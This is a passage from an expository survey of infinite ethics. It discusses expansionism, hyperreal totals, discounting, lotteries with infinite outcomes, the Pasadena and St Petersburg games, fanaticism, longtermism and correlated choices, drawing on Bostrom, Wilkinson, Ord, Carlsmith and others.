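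An example that Askell takes from Hamkins and Montero shows that the ranking of two worlds can depend on how we match the lives in them. Dan and Daniela have lives with no first or last day, and their welfare rises by 1 every day, with no lower or upper limit. Dan reaches zero a day before Daniela. A world containing only Dan is better than one containing only Daniela if we match their lives by date, but the two worlds are equally good if we match the days on which they reach zero.

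Expansionism fails for some arrangements even when all the places match. Bostrom considers worlds made of two endless rows, an opening row with a beginning and no end, and a closing row with an end and no beginning. The first world has a value of 2 everywhere in the opening row and 1 everywhere in the closing row. The second has 1 everywhere except for a single 2 in the closing row. The first world is better at infinitely many places and worse at only one. But a region that starts at that one place and grows by finite steps never reaches the opening row, so expansionism cannot rank the two worlds.

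### Whose clock?

Expansionism measures distances in space and time, which depend on how fast the observer is moving, and no experiment can show which observer is really at rest. Wilkinson illustrates the problem with Erid, a planet whose civilisation will last for ever. A visiting spacecraft would set Erid's whole planetary system drifting very slowly, without making anyone's life better or worse. If we treat the undisturbed system as at rest, the drifting planet moves ever further from any starting point, so in the long run the growing ball reaches its lives later. By expansionism's standard, the visit then makes the world worse. From the viewpoint of the drifting inhabitants, the undisturbed planet moves away, so the visit makes the world better.

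One could let the verdict depend on the speed of the person judging, but Wilkinson finds it absurd that an outcome could improve because someone speeds up. One could require observers at every speed to agree, but then the rule says nothing about Erid. Arntzenius suggested using a measure on which all observers do agree, the spacetime interval. In one dimension of space, with units chosen so that light travels one unit of distance per unit of time, it is

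s² = Δx² − Δt²

where Δx is the separation in space and Δt the separation in time. The region within a fixed interval of a point is not a ball, however. It stretches endlessly along the paths that light would take, so it can contain infinitely many lives, and the original problem returns inside a single region.

Wilkinson's solution is to start from a point in the agent's past. Only a finite part of each region then overlaps with the future that the agent can affect, and the outcomes don't differ anywhere else. He also no longer requires every starting point to yield the same ranking. One is enough, provided that no other yields the opposite ranking. The two outcomes for Erid then rank as equally good, as they should. He argues for this in the flat spacetime of special relativity and only speculates that it carries over to most realistic curved spacetimes. The solution also relies on the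 worlds being alike outside one agent's future, so it ranks that agent's options but not infinite universes in general.

### Infinite totals as numbers

Another approach gives infinite worlds totals that are numbers, using the hyperreals. Bostrom represents a hyperreal by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. Sequences that differ in only finitely many entries stand for the same hyperreal, so using people's welfare levels as the entries would bring back paralysis, because one person's gain would change a single entry and disappear. He therefore uses running totals, in which a gain carries through to every later entry:

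| Welfare | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 1, 3, 1, … | 1, 2, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |

Here ω is the hyperreal represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, and so on. Raising one person from 1 to 3 adds exactly 2 to the total, wherever that person stands in the row.

The difficulty comes when neither sequence stays ahead. Compare an empty world, whose running totals are all 0, with the world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, and so on, whose running totals repeat 1, −1, 0. The second world's total is higher at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, lower at positions 2, 5, 8 and so on, and equal at positions 3, 6, 9 and so on. The hyperreal approach settles such cases with a free ultrafilter, a rule that classes some sets of positions as "large". Exactly one of any set and the set of all remaining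 positions is large, and no finite set is. Exactly one of the three sets of positions above must be large, and that set decides the comparison. Depending on the ultrafilter, the second world is better than the empty one, worse or exactly as good, and nothing about the people in it favours one ultrafilter over another.

Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops this approach into a general theory of infinite sums and integrals. He avoids choosing an ultrafilter by counting a comparison as settled only if it holds under every ultrafilter. This gives the same ranking as the overtaking criterion, an older rule in economics on which one stream of welfare is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead. Ord's theory therefore ranks no more pairs than the older rule, but it also measures how much better one world is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain.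 It also distinguishes sizes of infinity that other methods treat as the same. If only years 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on contain a unit of welfare, the future is worth about √ω, which is infinite but an infinitely small fraction of ω. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could live for ever on finite energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Ord estimates that such a future might be worth only about log ω.

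Ord keeps Pareto, applied to moments in time, and the rule that reordering finitely many values changes nothing. He gives up that rule for infinitely many values. Delay can then make a stream worse. Putting one empty year before the stream 1, 2, 3, and so on turns it into 0, 1, 2, 3, and so on, which is worth ω less. Taking 1 unit from every year would produce the same stream, so it is worse by Pareto, although ω seems a large loss for a year's wait.

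No choice of number system can remove the conflict. Ord cites work by Zame, Lauwers and Dubey showing that any ranking of infinite streams that satisfies both principles he keeps either leaves some pairs unranked or depends on choices that nobody can write down.

Ord thinks the oddities of Hilbert's hotel come from Cantor's coarse way of measuring infinity, and that hyperreals give a more intuitive picture. He is right about new arrivals, since one more happy person increases the hyperreal total. But swapping rooms can still change the total. His method values a corridor with the repeating pattern 1, 0, 0 at about ω/3 and one with the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0 at about 2ω/3, though the same guests could form either pattern.

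The method also needs a place to start adding. Bostrom gives the example of a row with welfare …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, endless in both directions. Working outwards from −1 gives running totals of −1, −3, −5 and so on, but working outwards from 1 gives 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the same row is infinitely bad or infinitely good depending on the starting point. Ord acknowledges that physical space has no privileged starting point and that his theory needs substantial further development before it could apply to a universe like ours. He also sees no way to apply it to people without reference to their positions.

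### Discounting by distance

Economists often avoid infinite totals by giving later welfare less weight. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the stream 1, 1, 1, and so on is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which is 2. Askell objects that this can sacrifice infinitely many future people for a few nearer ones, citing Lauwers's example of a forest. In the simplest version, careful use gives every generation 0.25. The other option gives the first generation 0.1 and the second 1, but destroys the forest and leaves every later generation with nothing. With the same halving weights, careful use is worth 0.5 and destroying the forest is worth 0.6.

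In an infinite universe, we would have to discount by distance in space as well. The world would then improve if unhappy people moved further away from us, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom adds that discounting doesn't guarantee a finite total. If welfare doubles at each step while its weight halves, every step adds the same amount, so the total is still infinite.

### Judging from here

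Perhaps we should stop judging acts by the value of the whole universe. Knutzen argues in *Every History* that an infinite universe probably contains every finite course of events that the laws of physics allow. Suppose you can help someone, Ayumi. Elsewhere, infinitely many near-copies of you face the same choice about near-copies of her, and perhaps two-thirds of them help. Your decision changes neither which histories occur nor that proportion, which depends on physical laws. It makes a difference to Ayumi, but it doesn't change the moral quality of the world as a whole.

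An expansionist would reject that last step. If Ayumi is better off and nothing else changes, every region that includes her contains more welfare, so the world is better. Knutzen's conclusion follows only if a world's moral quality depends on which kinds of history it contains and in what proportions. In an infinite universe, those proportions are as insensitive to a single act as averages are.

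If an argument concludes that our choices are unimportant, Knutzen thinks it far more likely that the argument contains a mistake than that our reasons to help people in need are an illusion. He proposes that ethics needs a "view from here", which applies principles about promoting good to our own local history. He leans toward nonconsequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act doesn't depend only on how good its results are, but he says that consequentialists could adopt the same restriction.

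The restriction helps only if our local history is finite. Knutzen assumes it is, because he expects the universe around us to run down until life is impossible. Wilkinson expects our acts to go on changing events forever. If he is right, "here" already includes infinitely many people, and we need a way to rank what happens to them.

Carlsmith thinks infinite cases end the hope of a simple utilitarianism, but he also calls them "everyone's problem". He imagines God choosing between creating an infinite heaven and an infinite hell. Tossing a coin would clearly be wrong, and people who base ethics on duty or virtue would presumably agree. A view that judges from local history cannot explain why, because there is no such history before the choice.

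## What should we do when infinite outcomes are possible?

God's choice between an infinite heaven and an infinite hell is easy partly because God knows what each option will bring. People lack this knowledge, so each of their options is a lottery that could lead to any of several worlds. Even a perfect ranking of worlds would not tell them which lottery to choose.

### From worlds to lotteries

If someone likes tea more than water and water more than coffee, we still can't tell whether she would swap her water for a coin toss between tea and coffee. That depends on how much more she likes one drink than another. For finite worlds, the standard method is to compare expected values, which weight each possible total by its probability. Most rankings of infinite worlds give only an order, so there are no totals to weight.

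*Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) compares two options. The first is certain to produce a world where welfare alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The second gives a 50% chance of a world where everyone has welfare 2 and a 50% chance of a world where everyone has 0. The world of 2s is the best of the three and the world of 0s is the worst. But the differences in value between them are all infinite, so we can't say whether the chance of the best world is worth the risk of the worst.

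Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, gets around this by working out the expected welfare at each location first. In Wilkinson's example, the coin toss gives every location an expected welfare of 1, which beats 1, 0, 1, 0. *On infinite ethics* has a harder case, in which each lottery gives an even chance of two worlds:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
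| Lottery A, one world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Lottery A, other world | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
| **Lottery A, expected** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | … |
| Lottery B, one world | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | … |
| Lottery B, other world | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | … |
| **Lottery B, expected** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

We can now compare the two rows of expected values as if they were worlds. B's running total is behind by 1 at the first location and by 0.5 at the second, but it is ahead by 1.5 at the third and by 7 at the fourth, and it stays ahead, so B is better under expansionism.

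The method needs locations that match across all the possible worlds. Carlsmith supposes that there are two kinds of spacetime whose locations can't be matched. One lottery gives a 99% chance of −1 at every location in the first kind and a 1% chance of 2 at every location in the second. The other lottery keeps the same probabilities but swaps the −1 and the 2. It looks far better, but we can't calculate an expected value for each location in either lottery.

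Wilkinson has a more serious objection. He imagines an energy source that would benefit humanity briefly and then pollute for ever. The longer it took to start working, the larger the benefit would be. Suppose the benefit has a 1/2<sup>n</sup> chance of going to generation n, and is then worth 2<sup>n</sup>, while the pollution causes a loss of 1/2 to the first generation, 1/3 to the second, 1/4 to the third and so on. Every generation has an expected benefit of 1, which is more than it loses, so by Arntzenius's method we should use the energy source. But the benefit is finite whichever generation gets it, and the losses add up to infinity, so we would know in advance that we were making the world worse.

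Wilkinson's alternative is to add up the differences between the two options within each possible outcome, and only then bring in the probabilities. By this method, the energy source is the worse option. The method also requires giving up the seemingly harmless principle that a lottery is better if it raises expected welfare at every location. In infinite cases, this principle conflicts with the principle that a lottery is better if every one of its possible outcomes is better, an impossibility result listed in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023). Giving up the principle about locations seems the smaller loss here, since every generation is counting on a benefit that only one of them will get.

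### A gamble with no expected value

Order can matter even when there is only one person and every prize is finite. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prizes grow, and every second one is a penalty:

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Prize × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
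| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| n | 1/2<sup>n</sup> | (−1)<sup>n−1</sup> 2<sup>n</sup>/n | (−1)<sup>n−1</sup>/n |

The last column is the series that illustrated Riemann's theorem. Adding its terms in the order of the tosses would give an expected value of about 0.693, but putting two negative terms after each positive one would give half that. The order of the terms doesn't change the game, so the game has no expected value. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover suggest that further axioms about preference might settle what the game is worth.

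The older St Petersburg game has only positive prizes, paying $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Its expected value is infinite, although the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Ord's hyperreals can give this game a definite infinite value, but the value again depends on the order in which the terms are added. Adding toss by toss gives ω, while adding prize by prize, with a zero for each amount the game never pays, gives roughly the logarithm of ω, which is far smaller. Either value is more than the game can pay, since every prize is finite. Someone who trusted the calculation would swap a guaranteed infinite good for a ticket that was certain to pay only a finite prize.

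Many decision theorists avoid such games by putting an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Ord objects that this changes our values in finite cases too, because the value added by an extra happy life would then have to depend on how many other happy lives there were.

These games may be less artificial than they look. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the future of humanity may have no expected value even if every possible future is finite. In his model, civilisation spreads through space in clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying. The average year in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad. Enormous futures are then improbable, but still likely enough that the good ones contribute an infinite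 positive amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so the sum is undefined.

If the model has any chance of being right, however small, the expected value of every option we have is undefined, so we can't use expected value theory even to say that an option is as good as itself. Wilkinson finds that several existing repairs to the theory fail for the kind of future the model describes, though a stronger one may work.

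### Fanaticism

If an infinite good is worth more than any finite good, a tiny chance of it seems to be worth more too. Accepting any finite cost for such a chance is called fanaticism, and Bostrom runs into it while looking for a way out of paralysis. He starts from the thought that the world may be finite even if it is probably infinite. Feeding the starving is better than genocide if the world is finite, and no worse if the world is infinite and nothing we do changes its total. That seems reason enough to feed the starving. His Extended Decision Rule builds on this idea in two steps:

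1. Choose the act that maximises the probability of infinite good minus the probability of infinite bad.
2. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

"Infinite good" here means a world with infinite good and at most finite bad, and "infinite bad" means the reverse. A world with infinite amounts of both counts towards neither.

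The second step matters only in an exact tie. Suppose an act would raise the chance of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% and certainly destroy a million human species. The rule requires the act, even though it would almost certainly bring about no infinite good. People who reject Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice, can say that they don't want heaven infinitely much. Bostrom points out that people who value a world by adding up the welfare in it can't give this reply, because the sum is infinite whatever they want.

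A defender of the rule may reply that remote infinite possibilities cancel out. For each far-fetched story in which genocide leads to infinite good, we can invent an equally likely one in which it leads to infinite bad. The first step then ends in a tie, and we decide on ordinary finite considerations. Bostrom answers that the cancellation would have to be exact. We base our probabilities for such stories on loose analogies, the opinions of authorities and gut feelings, and it would be almost miraculous if they always balanced perfectly. If they don't, the smallest difference determines the choice. The reply then makes matters worse, because a mere hunch could justify the genocide.

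Bostrom thinks a different defence is stronger. Perhaps the most likely way to get infinite good is for our descendants to discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many happy people. Ending world hunger probably makes that a little more likely, and genocide probably makes it a little less likely, so the rule would recommend roughly what common morality does. But this makes the wrongness of genocide depend on a guess about future physics, which is surely not why genocide is wrong.

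The rule also treats all worlds with both infinite good and infinite bad alike, which is a fault even when no small probabilities are involved. Carlsmith imagines a heaven in which infinitely many people live in bliss forever, except that each of them once gets a speck of dust in the eye. The specks add up to infinite bad, so this heaven counts for nothing in the first step. The rule would give it up for a tiny chance of a single slightly happy lizard that lives forever, even if the remaining probability was on eternal torture for infinitely many people who each get one lick of a lollipop. Some people are willing to accept fanaticism because infinite goods are enormous, but that can't justify this choice, since the heaven contains infinitely more happiness than the lizard's life on any sensible way of comparing them.

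One could ignore very small probabilities. Bostrom replies that if the threshold is low enough for us to consider nuclear accidents, we must also consider infinite worlds, which are more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor. Ignoring infinite worlds regardless of their probability would distort ordinary decisions. For example, a research council choosing between two physics projects would have to favour the one whose theory implies a finite universe, even if the other project was slightly stronger. Ord suspects that the answer depends on how much morality can demand. An act with a tiny chance of infinite good might be better, but we might still be permitted not to do it. On this view, we would not be obliged to destroy a million species for such a chance, but destroying them would still be better.

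### Longtermism in an infinite world

Longtermists argue that because the future could contain an enormous number of people, our effects on it matter more than our effects on the present. The usual argument adds up everyone's welfare, counts people equally wherever and whenever they live, and weights each outcome by its probability. An infinite future creates problems for each of these steps. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that there are reasonable ways to extend this kind of reasoning to infinite worlds, and that many of them support the usual argument when we can predictably affect only a finite part of the world. They also conclude that improbable cases in which our predictable effects are infinite remain unsolved.

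They base the second conclusion on a principle that nearly all the proposed extensions share. For each location, we take the change our choice makes to the probability of each welfare level and multiply it by that level. We then add up the results, and accept the verdict only if it is the same whatever order we add them in. Suppose infinitely many distant people each have an even chance of a welfare of 0 or 1 whatever we do, and our choice affects only three people's prospects. If the expected welfare of those three adds up to 3 under one option and 2 under the other, the first is better. This holds even if our choice changes which of the distant people are lucky, as long as it leaves their chances the same.

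This is useful because our acts may have endless effects that nobody can foresee. Current physics suggests that the universe will run down until ordinary life is impossible, and the effects of our acts can't travel faster than light, so we can affect only finitely many ordinary lives. But in some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations will keep producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever afterwards. Our choices today might affect which brains appear, but we have no evidence that one choice would lead to happier brains than another. Their prospects are therefore the same either way, and we can leave them out. Rita, whose choice between a paper and the television will change who exists for the rest of time, can reason in the same way about places in the distant future.

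The difficulty is that some effects might be both infinite and predictable. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time and so simulate infinitely many minds. Anything that helps humanity survive this century makes that slightly more likely. If it raises the chance that infinitely many happy people will exist from 50% to 51%, it is clearly an improvement. Tarsney and Wilkinson give three cases that are much less clear:

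| What the choice affects | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mixed population exists | 50% chance of 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 51% chance of the same population |
| Who is in it | 50% chance of 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 50% chance of the same pattern, with different people |
| How unequal it is | 50% chance of 2, 6, 2, 6, …; otherwise 3, 4, 3, 4, … | 51% chance of 2, 6, 2, 6, …; otherwise 3, 4, 3, 4, … |

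Their shared principle doesn't settle how the options compare in any of the three cases. The natural general rule for judging the options in the second case equally good is Neutrality, which conflicts with Pareto. Expansionism can rank the options in the third case if the people are arranged in space as they are in the table, because each pair of neighbours has a total of 8 units in the unequal society and 7 in the other. But its ranking would then depend on how people are arranged, with the results we saw for Balmy and Blustery.

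If we can compare infinite effects, they strengthen the case for longtermism, since nearly all of them lie in the far future. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that any extension in the spirit of the usual argument will be fanatical about such effects. This support is awkward because the trillions of people who might live in a long finite future, who make longtermism attractive to many people, would matter only for breaking ties. If we can't compare infinite effects, there may be no better option in exactly the choices longtermists care about most, those that affect humanity's survival or its lasting values.

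One response is to give up assumptions of the usual argument for longtermism. We could discount the future, care mainly about those close to us, count only people who will exist whatever we do, or ignore small probabilities. Each option weakens that case, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think each has worse problems than the theories they defend.

Carlsmith sees a further tension between longtermism and expansionism, his current favourite among the theories of infinite worlds. Longtermists usually say that it doesn't matter when someone lives, but expansionism makes positions in space and time matter a great deal. He thinks this might lead us to question other claims of neutrality, though he concedes that expansionism doesn't imply that people matter more if they live nearer to us. This seems to be only a small problem for longtermists, because expansionism still lets us swap the welfare at any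 finite number of places without making the world better or worse, and they need no more than that when the future at stake is finite.

### Choices that copies share

The infinite effects discussed so far require new physics, but an infinite universe and an unusual view of choice may be enough. According to evidential decision theory, the best act is the one we would be most pleased to learn we had done, taking into account what it tells us about things we don't cause. Suppose you can give $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. If the universe contains infinitely many people almost exactly like you who face the same choice, your giving is strong evidence that they give too. Carlsmith points out that evidential decision theory then treats your donation as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act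 brings about, treats it as saving one life.

Bostrom suggests that this could help with fanaticism. If you save a drowning child, that is evidence that your copies are saving drowning children throughout the universe, which would raise the average welfare per region by a finite amount. An ordinary rescue then has infinite stakes too, and the link between the act and the infinite good is much stronger than in scenarios involving gods or undiscovered physics, so remote possibilities would no longer overwhelm everyday morality. This advantage disappears if some infinite goods are infinitely greater than others, because a tiny chance of a greater one would again override the rescue.

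Correlated choices also don't solve the problem of ranking. We need something like expansionism to conclude that infinitely many lives matter more than infinitely many holidays, because both groups are infinite. Carlsmith considers the hopeful possibility that we should just do as much good as we can locally, and so improve infinitely many places at once. He doubts that it will be so simple, since our choices may also be correlated with those of beings very unlike us.

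His advice is to help civilisation reach a wiser and more capable future, and to let our successors decide what to do about infinities. He is wary of drastic acts based on present theories, such as converting to Catholicism because it seems slightly more probable than other religions. This is sensible advice for people who don't yet have a theory, but a more capable civilisation might create infinitely many bad lives along with infinitely many good ones. Making such a future more likely is the first of Tarsney and Wilkinson's hard cases. The advice depends on wiser people being able to avoid such a future, or at least to tell whether it would be worth it.

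### Is the value we can affect finite?

David Manheim and Anders Sandberg have argued that all the value relevant to our decisions is finite. In a comment on *On infinite ethics*, Manheim complains that infinite ethics gets too much attention given how little it bears on real decisions. He says the physical theories that imply an infinite universe also strongly favour a finite limit on how much of it we can affect. Those theories may be wrong, but most past changes in physics have tightened the limits on what is possible, so an error is no reason to expect the limits to disappear. He adds that some ideas attract attention because they are interesting rather than plausible, and that people with limited time should ask for more than a non-zero probability before taking them seriously.

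Carlsmith replies that he accepts the physics but is concerned about the remaining chance that it is wrong, and about the possibility of correlated choices, which don't need causal influence. He also thinks an ethical theory should cover physically impossible cases, since we have firm judgements about some of them, such as God's choice between heaven and hell.

Manheim doubts that we should build theories on such judgements. He compares doing so to a mistake in machine learning, using an example from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A model trained only on small black cats may learn a rule that excludes large grey cats and includes small black dogs. People who find utilitarianism plausible in familiar cases may turn it into a rule too early and apply it to cases far outside their experience. This is a fair warning against relying on intuitions about lizards that live for ever. It has less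 force against Pareto, because we would need some further reason to abandon that principle when more people benefit.

If we could be certain of an upper limit on the value we can affect, we could rule out causal infinite effects. We could also dismiss Wilkinson's worry about the finite future, because a quantity with fixed limits always has a finite expected value. Without certainty, we have to decide whether to ignore the remaining chance that there is no limit. Ignoring it is easier to defend than ignoring infinite worlds altogether. Bostrom's comparison with nuclear accidents relies on the high probability that the universe is infinite, whereas the chance that we can cause infinite effects may be far lower. Correlated choices are harder to ignore because they require only a cosmology that many physicists take seriously and a theory of choice that Carlsmith considers his best guess.
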